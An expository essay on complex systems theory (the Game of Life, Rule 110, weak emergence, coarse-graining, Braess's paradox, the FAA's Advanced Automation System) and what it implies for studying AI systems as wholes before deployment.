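# Complex systems engineering and the case for studying emergent behaviour in AI before deployment

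## Complex systems and the argument for studying them before use

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard or impossible to infer from the properties of those parts and the rules they follow. Insect colonies, cities, social networks and financial markets are common examples. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add AI systems, the processes that train them and the settings in which people use them. If they are right, developers may be unable to know how such a system will behave without studying it as a whole, and they have to decide whether to do that before the system goes into use.

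### Complicated and complex

A complicated system may have many parts, but people can work out its behaviour from its design. A watchmaker with the drawings of a mechanical watch, for example, can state what each wheel does and predict how the hands will turn. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, puts most traditional engineering in this class and treats complex systems as different "in kind, not degree".

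Herbert Simon had taken a more moderate position in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), and Kolt and colleagues adopt his definition. Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI research, declined to define a complex system formally, but roughly described it as having "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He considered the whole more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense, because even someone who knows every part and every rule by which the parts affect one another will find it "not a trivial matter" to work out what the whole is like. A person could believe that the parts explain everything in principle and still have to study wholes in practice, a position Simon called pragmatic holism.

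"Not trivial" is a matter of degree, and Simon used the word "complex" broadly, even for watches, which in the stricter sense are only complicated. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so an unfinished one falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts and joins ten of those into a larger one, so he loses little work when the phone rings. Simon estimated that, with a one in a hundred chance of an interruption for each part added, Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

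The parable illustrates a claim about evolution, that complex things arise much faster if they can form from stable parts within parts. Simon also thought that this layered structure helps people understand complex systems, since they can analyse one subsystem at a time. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his paper, questions whether this works everywhere. Where small differences in starting conditions lead to large differences in outcome, an analyst may be unable to separate the effects of connected subsystems.

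### Local rules and global behaviour in the Game of Life

Local rules specify what each part does in response to its surroundings. Global behaviour is what the system as a whole does. A game that the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised shows how far apart the two can lie. Martin Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American*. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or empty, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. There are three rules:

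- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with four or more live neighbours dies of overcrowding, and one with a single live neighbour or none dies of isolation.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

All the births and deaths happen at the same moment, and one round of them is a generation. Here are five live cells, marked `#`, and what the rules make of them over four generations:

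```
   0           1           2           3           4

. # . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .     . . . .
. . # .     # . # .     . . # .     . # . .     . . # .
# # # .     . # # .     # . # .     . . # #     . . . #
. . . .     . # . .     . # # .     . # # .     . # # #
```

In the starting pattern, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two empty cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one at the left end of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three. In each later generation, two cells again die and two come alive. After four generations the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right. Conway called it a glider, and on an otherwise empty board it keeps moving this way for ever.

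None of the three rules involves movement. Cells stay in place and switch on or off according to a count of their neighbours, but the pattern called the glider travels across the grid. Anyone can check this with pencil and paper, but it would be hard to deduce the glider from the rules. Richard Guy instead spotted it in 1969 while Conway's group was tracking a different five-cell pattern, the R pentomino.

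The R pentomino was a harder case. When Gardner wrote, Conway had followed it for 460 generations without learning its fate. Longer runs have since shown that it settles down after 1,103 generations, with 116 live cells. Straight rows of cells are also hard to predict, because what happens to a row of one length is little guide to what happens to another. According to Gardner, a row of five turns into four small oscillating figures, a row of six vanishes, a row of seven settles into a stable arrangement, a row of ten becomes an oscillator that repeats every fifteen generations, and rows of fourteen and fifteen vanish.

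Conway conjectured that no finite pattern in his own Game of Life could grow without limit, and offered $50 for a proof or disproof by the end of the year. According to *The Game of Life*, a web page hosted at Stanford, R. William Gosper of MIT disproved the conjecture by finding a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing new gliders.

Life is a hand-picked example and may not be typical, though, because Conway experimented for a long time to find rules whose results would be unpredictable. Some limits on its behaviour could still be deduced from the rules. Conway proved that no pattern can travel diagonally faster than the glider does, and that none can move horizontally or vertically into empty space at more than one cell every two generations. Life shows that simple rules, known in full, can produce behaviour that their author did not foresee, but it does not show how often this happens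 in systems that people build for a purpose.

### Emergence, feedback and adaptation

The glider is a case of emergence. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) follows the usual definition, under which emergent behaviour belongs to the whole system, arises through the interaction of its components, and does not follow from their individual behaviour. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also require that the whole allow a new and shorter description that still predicts what it will do. The glider meets this requirement too, because an observer who recognises one can forecast its path from the rule "one cell diagonally every four generations" without counting neighbours. Engineers rely on the same kind of emergence when they build a bridge without using quantum mechanics. Emergent behaviour can therefore be predictable, and a whole can be easier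 to predict than a list of its parts would suggest.

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns as part of its input, so that an effect can strengthen or weaken itself. Kolt and colleagues give the example of software that predicts house prices. Its predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then shape its next predictions.

Adaptation means that the parts of a system change their behaviour in response to what happens to them. Life has plenty of feedback, since each cell affects the neighbours that later affect its own state, but it has no adaptation because its rules never change. AI agents do adapt. An agent, as the term is now commonly used, is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and takes in the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, points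 out that agents working together adjust both to their shared environment and to one another's strategies. A group's behaviour may therefore change somewhat between one test and the next.

### The argument in five steps

The case for studying AI systems as wholes before anyone puts them to use goes like this:

1. In some systems, nobody can derive the global behaviour from the local rules.
2. For such systems, checking the design and the parts does not establish how the whole will behave.
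3. Capable AI systems, singly or in groups, are such systems.
4. Controlled study of the whole can reveal a useful share of its behaviour.
5. Some of that behaviour could do serious or irreversible harm, so learning of it before release is worth the delay.

The conclusion is that developers should study such systems as wholes before deploying them.

The phrase "nobody can" in step 1 is stronger than Simon's "not trivial", and it is ambiguous. It might mean that no derivation exists, that one exists but amounts to running the system (which philosophers call weak emergence), or only that nobody has managed it yet. The last reading may be enough for the practical conclusion, because a company that has to decide about a release this month can't use a derivation that someone might find in ten years. But on that reading, if researchers learn to predict a network's behaviour from its internals,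 step 1 stops applying to that network.

Safety engineers accepted something like step 2 long before the current AI systems existed. They treat safety as a property of the composed system because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts in applying their work to AI. Reid and colleagues argue that a group of agents may likewise fail even if each agent passes its own evaluation, through behaviour that takes many rounds of interaction to develop. Their advice is to "test the system, not its components". Checks on components are still useful, because many of the group failures that Reid and colleagues examine begin as the failure of one agent, which then spreads or grows.

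Step 3 is the central empirical claim, and showing that AI systems resemble complex systems is not enough to establish it. Kolt and colleagues list properties that AI systems share with recognised complex systems: feedback loops, abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, and failures that cascade from one connected system to the next. A system could have all of these properties and still be analysable in the ways that matter for safety.

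Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical on different grounds. They hold that very little of what people call emergent in large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, is emergent in the technical sense, and that the familiar ideas of learning and compression explain most of it. They find no proof that these models have the compact internal organisation that would support a simpler description, and they cite research at the AI company Anthropic according to which only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. If that is so, their scepticism is less reassuring than it seems, because the models may fail the test for emergence and be harder to predict for the same reason.

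Step 3 also does not cover everything sold as AI. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that they rarely set out to build systems of connected agents. The agents that dealt with customers had narrow tasks and strict limits, often with only one agent active at a time and a clean hand-off to the next, which left little room for unexpected group behaviour. An ordinary design check may be enough for such a product. The argument is about more capable systems with more freedom to act, and it gets stronger as firms connect them.

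Steps 1 and 4 are in tension. If running a system is the only way to learn what it does, then it has to be studied as a whole, which supports the argument. But the same sensitivity that prevents a system's behaviour from being derived may also make a trial run a poor guide to its behaviour in use. This problem does not arise in Life, because every run of the R pentomino is identical, but tests of AI agents always take place under conditions that differ from those of use.

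Reid and colleagues describe how large the difference can be. The number of possible states multiplies as agents join the group. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat each run many times. Existing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in deployment. For this reason, step 4 is limited to a "useful share" of the behaviour. Much of the dispute is about how large a share testers can uncover.

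Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time anyone properly understands what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with a pandemic, in which border closures work best before the evidence is complete. Where harm spreads exponentially, waiting multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions is often only additive. They acknowledge an old objection to precaution, that it can mean forgoing the benefits of a new technology to avoid harms that never come.

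Their own advice also does not fit neatly with the argument for study before deployment. They want regulators to act on partial findings, such as interim results from teams that probe a model for dangerous abilities. Requiring thorough study would defeat that purpose if governments waited for it to finish before acting. The balance also varies by case, and Reid and colleagues allow that where the possible harm is minor, an organisation may reasonably accept more failures and fewer controls.

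### Two other conclusions from the same first step

Some critics of AI start from the same gap between rules and behaviour but reach different conclusions. Richard Loosemore, who presented his critique to AI researchers from 2005 onward, concluded that AI needs different design methods because the usual ones will fail if intelligence depends on complexity. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went further and concluded that human-level AI is impossible.

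Each of these conclusions depends on a premise that the case for prior study does not need. The claim about design requires that intelligence itself depend on interactions that stop engineers reasoning backwards from the behaviour they want to the mechanisms that would produce it. The claim of impossibility requires a stronger premise, roughly that people cannot build what they cannot model. The Game of Life is a small counterexample to the general form of that premise, because Conway got the unpredictable behaviour he wanted by trying out rules, without a theory from which he could have derived it.

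The same evidence can also affect the three conclusions differently. If a company built a highly capable system by ordinary methods, that would count against the claim about design, and if the system matched human abilities, it would refute the claim of impossibility. The case for prior study would still hold in both cases, because the company would have a powerful system whose behaviour nobody had derived beforehand.

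## When the behaviour of a whole can be derived from its parts

Step 1 of the argument holds that in some systems nobody can derive the global behaviour from the local rules. Philosophers, computer scientists and physicists have each made this claim precise. Some versions have been proved, but only for particular questions about particular systems. Forecasters can often still predict a good deal if they don't try to predict the details.

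### Strong and weak emergence

A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it cannot be derived from the facts about the parts, even with complete knowledge of them and unlimited computing power. According to the philosophical paper *Varieties of Emergence*, the "British emergentists" of the 1920s used "emergence" in this sense, and philosophers still most often do.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) criticised a version of emergence in which the whole acts on its parts through a power not derived from them. He granted that such a power is logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also complained that its defenders kept citing the same papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them about twenty-five years old. This suggested to him that no active science needed the idea.

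Bedau's own notion, weak emergence, is more modest. When the parts of a system change by a definite rule, a state of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule and outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step and looking at the result. His example is the R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to let the game run.

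Anyone who recognises the glider can forecast its path without running the simulation, even though it is on the same board and follows the same rules. Weak emergence therefore depends on the question being asked about a system, which may be unpredictable in one respect but quite predictable in another.

Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, not on what anyone knows. Even an imaginary calculator of enormous speed would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster than people can. *Varieties of Emergence* uses a looser definition, under which a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. Under that definition, a phenomenon stops being emergent as people learn to expect it. Bedau's version makes a more definite claim, which matters because critics such as the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that "emergence"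 explains nothing.

The case for studying AI systems before deployment needs only weak emergence. An AI system's outputs follow from its program, the numbers stored in it, its inputs and any random draws. If some aspect of its behaviour can be derived from these only by simulation, developers who have not run the system do not know that aspect. Weak emergence also gives some hope for testing, since in principle a copy of the program will do the same thing under identical conditions. But simulating a deployed system would require the inputs that users and other software will send it, which nobody has in advance.

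### Computational irreducibility and Rule 110

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, called the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. To learn the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, one has to run it for a million steps or do an equivalent amount of computing. He drew the idea from experiments with elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than Life. Each is a single row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

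Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour: those that settle down, those that become periodic or nested, those that look random, and those that produce localised structures which travel and collide. He conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that his definition of irreducibility is somewhat loose. It is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine, and Wolfram allowed for some "superficial" reducibility without clearly defining its limits.

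Mathematicians have made this idea precise for the cellular automaton Rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells keep their values (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). In 1985 Wolfram conjectured that the rule is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

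*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the two-step proof that Rule 110 can imitate any computer. Some cyclic tag systems can imitate any computer, and Rule 110 can imitate those systems. A cyclic tag system is a very simple computer that works on a string of 0s and 1s and cycles through a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current string from the list to the end. Rule 110's starting row has to contain a central pattern with a repeating pattern on each side, which together hold the program and its data.

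Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever halt. A family of questions is called undecidable if no single algorithm always answers them correctly. Because Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can run any program, some questions about its future are undecidable too. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a certain travelling pattern will ever appear, given the central part of the starting row. If the question covered only the first thousand steps, anyone could answer it by running the rule that far.

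A cell's value after *t* steps can depend only on the starting cells within *t* places of it, so we can compute it by filling in the triangle of values between them, which takes *t*² updates. For a thousand steps this is a million updates, which a laptop can do almost instantly. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (Griffeath and Moore, 1996) explains that predicting a cellular automaton is in the class P, which consists of problems whose solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of their size.

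Using many processors at once probably can't speed up the prediction of Rule 110 as drastically as it speeds up addition. One processor needs 999 additions, one after another, to add up a thousand numbers, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of the rule is among the hardest problems in P, meaning that every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If a huge number of processors could drastically speed up Rule 110, they could do the same for every problem in P, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof depended on showing that Rule 110 can imitate a computer far faster than the exponential time researchers had assumed it needed.

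*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from such results that finding the value of a cell in a later row requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". This claim goes somewhat beyond what anyone has proved. Wolfram acknowledges in his notes on Wolfram Science that there is no known way to establish for certain that parallel computing gives little help here. P-completeness also describes the hardest starting rows, so others may be easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, a row of 0s stays a row of 0s. P-completeness also allows modest savings, such as those from a program that handles several cells at a time.

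### Averages that no algorithm can compute

Some averages are no easier to predict than the details they summarise. In 1972, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that complex systems may have properties that nobody can deduce from the laws of their parts, but his examples were largely speculative. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) sought to prove his claim.

Their system is the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. Each point on a grid has a spin with the value 0 or 1, and the energy of the lattice depends on how neighbouring spins combine. An arrangement with the lowest possible energy is a ground state, and the magnetization is the share of spins with the value 1. In a periodic lattice the same block of interactions repeats over and over, so a physicist can write down the complete microscopic description on one page. The proof turns such a lattice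 into the record of a computation:

1. Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs one logical operation, with the input on one edge and the output on the opposite edge.
2. They tile the plane with these blocks so that each layer represents one time step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting cells, and the ground state then contains the automaton's whole history.
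3. They choose a universal automaton. The share of live cells, averaged over all time, depends on what the encoded program does, so no algorithm can compute it in every case.
4. They add "magnifiers", large patches of spins that become all 0 or all 1 depending on a single input. If the patches are big enough, they dominate the lattice, and its magnetization reveals the share of live cells.

An algorithm that gave the magnetization of every such lattice would therefore solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. The same reasoning applies to the correlations between spins at a given distance and to several other standard quantities. Other physicists have proved similar results for quantum systems. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024), for example, concerns the gap between the lowest energy and the next.

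Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs an infinite lattice, and that most scientists would agree the behaviour of any finite system is computable. They answer that physicists cannot understand real materials without concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. That reply is fair for magnets but has less force for AI, where every system is finite and the practical worry is what a system will do within some years of use. Still, the result removes any general assurance that averages are easy to predict. Magnetization is simple to predict in many lattices, but hopeless in one designed so that a single small signal determines the state of a large region.

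### Predicting the whole by leaving out detail

Wolfram's conjecture seems to leave physicists with little to do except run simulations. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that this conclusion assumes forecasters need infinite precision, when they usually want much less. Physicists often coarse-grain a system, replacing its detailed description with a simpler one that follows groups of parts or averages. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary rules.

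They cut the row into blocks of *N* cells and used a fixed recipe to give each block a single new value. Then they looked for a simpler rule that would update the new values without reference to the old ones. They accepted a rule only if running the original for *N* steps and then summarising gave exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the simpler rule for one step. They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants of these made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both.

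Rule 146 makes a good small example, because its output looks random. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and becomes 0 otherwise. Take blocks of three cells, and let a block count as "full" only if all three cells are 1. Here `#` stands for 1 and `.` for 0, and the cells beyond the edges are all 0:

```

full blocks
step 0    ...  ###  ###  ###  ...         . # # # .
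step 1    ..#  .##  ###  ##.  #..
step 2    .#.  ..#  ###  #..  .#.
step 3    #.#  .#.  ###  .#.  #.#         . . # . .
```

In the right-hand column, a block stays full only if it and both its neighbours were full. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, and one step of it corresponds to three steps of Rule 146. This always works because, under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row, so three 1s after three steps require nine at the start. Anyone can therefore predict that a solid stretch of 101 cells will shrink to a single cell after 50 steps, without running the rule or knowing anything about the surrounding cells.

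Some coarse-grainings match descriptions people already use. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, they got an exact rule for empty, flowing and jammed road.

The count of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, however. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof, and they could reduce it to a simple rule only in a way they call trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so a summary that records only whether a block reads 01010 is always blank after the first step. Several other reductions in their count are of this kind. Their less drastic coarse-grainings of Rule 110 merged block states whose differences have no lasting effect, which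 saved some computing but left a rule just as complex as the original. They did better with a universal automaton of 14 states, after filling in parts of its table that its inventors had left open. A simple rule could then track three kinds of lasting structure in it while ignoring everything else.

Finding a useful summary can also be harder than running the system. There is no formula for the recipe, so researchers have to search for it, and for blocks of seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) devised a more efficient search that covered all coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another up to that block size on a laptop. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells, but many led to trivial rules in which every cell immediately takes the same value. They found none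 for the 16 rules that still had no known coarse-graining, and nobody knows whether larger blocks would work for them.

Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its particles, has a much better record. An office room contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure on the walls is still easy to calculate from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. It is the sum of a vast number of small, nearly independent pushes, and the relative fluctuations in such a sum shrink with the square root of the number of pushes. For 10²⁵ molecules, the fluctuations are roughly one part in three trillion.

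The calculation depends on the molecules being nearly independent of one another. If they copied one another, a few could change how the rest behaved, and having many molecules would no longer keep the average steady. The magnifiers of Gu and colleagues are an extreme case, in which whole patches of spins follow one cell.

Herbert Simon offered a more general reason for optimism in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He thought that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the links within each subsystem are much stronger than the links between subsystems. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently, and over long periods it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others. His example is a well-insulated building with fairly thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures,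 each room evens out within hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear. An engineer can therefore forecast next week's temperatures using just one temperature per room.

Only some systems are nearly decomposable, so each one has to be checked. A system can also stop being nearly decomposable after it changes. For example, an operator who gives two previously separate programs access to the same files strengthens the link between them, and an analysis that treated them one at a time may no longer hold.

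### Chaos, randomness, opacity and superior intelligence

People call systems unpredictable for several other reasons, and these call for different remedies.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so an imperfect measurement soon ruins the forecast. Bedau treats this as one source of weak emergence among several. The R pentomino shows that weak emergence does not require chaos, because its starting pattern is exactly five cells, known without error. Some chaotic systems can also be predicted without simulation. If a number *x* between 0 and 1 changes at each step to 4*x*(1 − *x*), the sequence is chaotic, but its value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿ*θ*), where sin²*θ* is the starting value. With this formula, a forecaster can skip the intermediate steps and is limited only by how precisely she knows the starting value. She needs better measurement rather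 than the additional computing that weak emergence requires.

A random outcome does not follow from the rule and the starting state. Bedau's definition can accommodate chance by treating each accidental event as another outside condition, but it may then count too many things as emergent. A long record of coin tosses, for example, has no derivation shorter than going through the tosses, yet few people would call it emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, therefore adds a condition close to the one that Krakauer and colleagues set. The states of the whole must also be compressible into a shorter description, which excludes the coin tosses.

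Opacity is a lack of access or understanding. An outsider cannot predict a program whose code is secret, and an engineer may be unable to predict one whose code she can read but not follow. Inspection and better tools can remove opacity, but even full knowledge of the rules of the Game of Life gives no faster way to work out what the R pentomino will do. In practice, opacity and irreducibility are hard to tell apart. Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, and even for a rule as short as Rule 110, developing the ideas for proving universality took several years. When researchers cannot predict what a large AI system will do, they usually cannot say whether that behaviour is irreducible or whether they do not yet understand the system.

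Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a different argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict all the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But by definition the system is smarter than any person.

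The proof applies, at most, to someone who predicts by thinking. A person who runs a copy of the system on the same inputs can learn its decision without becoming any cleverer, just as anyone with a strong chess program can find out its move. The conclusion also concerns the complete list of actions, and leaves largely open whether people could predict some of them or rule some out. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He grants that statistical prediction may do better than chance, cites Israeli and Goldenfeld on what stays predictable, and notes that the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves but could foresee that it would try to win.

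Deep Blue is nearly the reverse of the R pentomino in Life, where the next step is trivial to predict but the final outcome is hard. A superior chess player's next move is hard to predict, but the outcome of the game is fairly safe to bet on. Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow from the proof, because safety might require only that certain things never happen, and one can sometimes establish that without predicting each action.

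### Which questions stay open to prediction

We can often prove limits on what a system can do even when no one can predict its future in detail. Rule 110 can run any program, but a change in one cell cannot affect another cell a thousand places away in fewer than a thousand steps. The pattern 01010 also never appears after the starting row, whatever that row is. Any five cells depend on seven cells one step earlier, and none of the 128 ways to fill those seven produces 01010. This result matters more for safety than it may seem to, because many safety requirements take the form "this pattern never occurs".

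Averages remain predictable when many parts contribute and few of them vary together. Scaling laws, for example, forecast a language model's average error from its size and training. But an average can hide the events that matter most. A rare combination of inputs that leads to disaster hardly changes the average, and a summary that merges it with harmless combinations won't show it.

A simulation can predict a system's exact behaviour over a limited time, but only for one starting state and one sequence of inputs. Checking all inputs takes far more computation. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible thousand-bit messages, so nobody can find out whether any of them makes a system misbehave by trying them all, even if each trial takes a billionth of a second. For AI systems, the number of possible inputs is likely to be a more serious obstacle than the number of steps in a run.

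Step 1 is true of open-ended questions about universal systems, for which no general method can exist, and of questions whose answers depend on details that every workable summary omits. Because it doesn't hold for complex systems in general, it supports the argument only if the dangerous behaviour of AI systems raises questions of these kinds, and no theorem about cellular automata can settle whether it does.

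Undecidability also leaves open whether a particular design can be analysed, because it means only that no algorithm handles every possible program. Gu and colleagues allow that someone may well be able to work out what a specific machine does. A designer who wants a predictable system can therefore choose one simple enough to analyse and give up whatever abilities that requires.

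## What engineering has learned from systems too complex to specify

Step 2 of the argument is that, when nobody can derive a system's behaviour, checking its design and parts does not establish how it will behave. Engineers met this problem long before large AI systems existed. Their experience mostly supports step 2, although they disagree about which failures came from complexity and which from poor management. They have also found ways to limit what a system can do without predicting everything it will do.

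### Specify, divide, build and join

In conventional systems engineering, engineers write down what the whole system must do, divide the system into parts, and specify each part and the interfaces between them. Teams then build and verify the parts, join them, and check the result against the original requirements. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) calls the assumption behind this method reductionism, the idea that an account of the whole can be put together from accounts of its parts.

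They still credit conventional engineering with making modern software much larger and more reliable than the software of the 1970s. They think it works well when one organisation controls every part and the relationships between the parts are few or change slowly. It also needs a definable problem with clear boundaries, and people who make decisions on technical grounds.

Sommerville and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a system may be hard to predict. Epistemic complexity comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a program has too many connections for anyone to trace. Better tools can reduce this kind of complexity. Inherent complexity comes from relationships that change as the system runs. For example, one program may check another's work less and less as the other proves reliable, then more strictly than ever after a failure. Engineers cannot fully analyse such relationships during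 development because they depend on conditions that arise only in use.

Components that have been verified can still fail when combined. *On Emergent Misbehavior*, by the SRI International computer scientist Rushby, explains that even if engineers prove that components A and B together guarantee property P, and that A and C together guarantee property Q, all three together may not guarantee P. In a car, A might be the shared data line, B the brakes and C the radio. If a failing radio floods the line with messages, the braking command arrives late, even though the brakes and the line both work as designed. According to Rushby, this kind of failure is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

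Engineers can also leave out a requirement, often because it can't be stated for any single part. "No collision" is an obvious goal for a self-driving car, but it can't be defined for the brakes or the steering alone. Rushby attributes all such failures to ignorance, and suspects that talk of emergence here is "more glitter than substance". His examples still support step 2, because they show that engineers can verify each part and miss what matters, even in a system that someone could have analysed.

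### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End through either A or B. Each route has one road that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it.

```
                A
     T/100    /   \    45 min
            /       \
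       Start         End
            \       /
     45 min   \   /    T/100
                B
```

The drivers divide equally, because a route with more traffic would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. Each journey then takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to try it needs 20 minutes to reach A and 20.01 minutes from B to End, which saves her almost 25 minutes. Others follow, because even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, which is faster than the 45-minute road to B. The road from B to End is likewise always faster than the 45-minute road from A to End. Everyone therefore drives from Start to A to B to End, and the journey takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes, so nobody does, although closing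 the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

An inspector who tested each road would find nothing wrong, since the old roads follow the same formulas as before and the link is perfect. The fault appears only in a model of the whole network that includes the drivers' choices. An engineer can derive this behaviour from such a model in a few lines of arithmetic, without a simulation, so it is not weakly emergent. Checking the parts may therefore be inadequate even where step 1 does not apply.

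Mathematicians have also found that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, a new road can increase the total travel time by at most a third once drivers have settled into their routes. In the example it rises by about 23 per cent. Real streets sometimes seem to show the paradox in reverse, as when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 and congestion fell. A single day is weak evidence, though, because some drivers may have stayed at home.

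### The Advanced Automation System

The FAA's Advanced Automation System was meant to replace the computers and workstations of US air traffic control. It was also supposed to let the agency merge more than 200 control facilities into 23. Dillingham (1998), in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, records how the estimates grew:

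| Year of estimate | Development cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988 | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| 1994 | up to $7.6 billion | as late as 2003 |

The FAA at first allowed the system to malfunction for no more than three seconds a year, while the equipment in use was allowed two hours. By the time the agency restructured the project in 1994, it had spent about $2.6 billion, and Dillingham counts $1.5 billion of that as wasted. The equipment linking radars and other outside systems to the control centres was already working and survived, while the FAA scaled back or replaced several other segments.

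Yaneer Bar-Yam, a physicist who studies complex systems, treats such failures as evidence against the method itself. *When Systems Engineering Fails* (Sal and Xianshun, 2023), a set of class slides on his work, notes that many large projects follow the example of the Manhattan Project and the space programme, and rest on the assumption that engineers understand the new technology well. In *About engineering complex systems* (2005), Bar-Yam argues that dividing up the work has fundamental limits when the parts of a highly complex system depend on one another.

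The auditors had a more ordinary explanation. In *Advanced Automation System*, also GAO testimony, Li (1994) blamed an overambitious plan, weak oversight of the contractor IBM, and the FAA's indecision about requirements. In *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, Hilburn, Squires and colleagues say the problems could reflect the "non-use or misuse" of systems engineering. They report that the project skipped or shortened tests and then built new software as if the earlier software worked. The requirements for a key component changed more than 500 times in 1990 alone, which meant rewriting 150,000 lines of code at a cost of $242 million.

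These explanations overlap, because changing a requirement is very expensive only when many parts depend on it. Bar-Yam's defenders could argue that missed schedules and endless rework are effects of interdependence, and they may be right. But almost any failed project could be described this way, which makes his explanation hard to refute.

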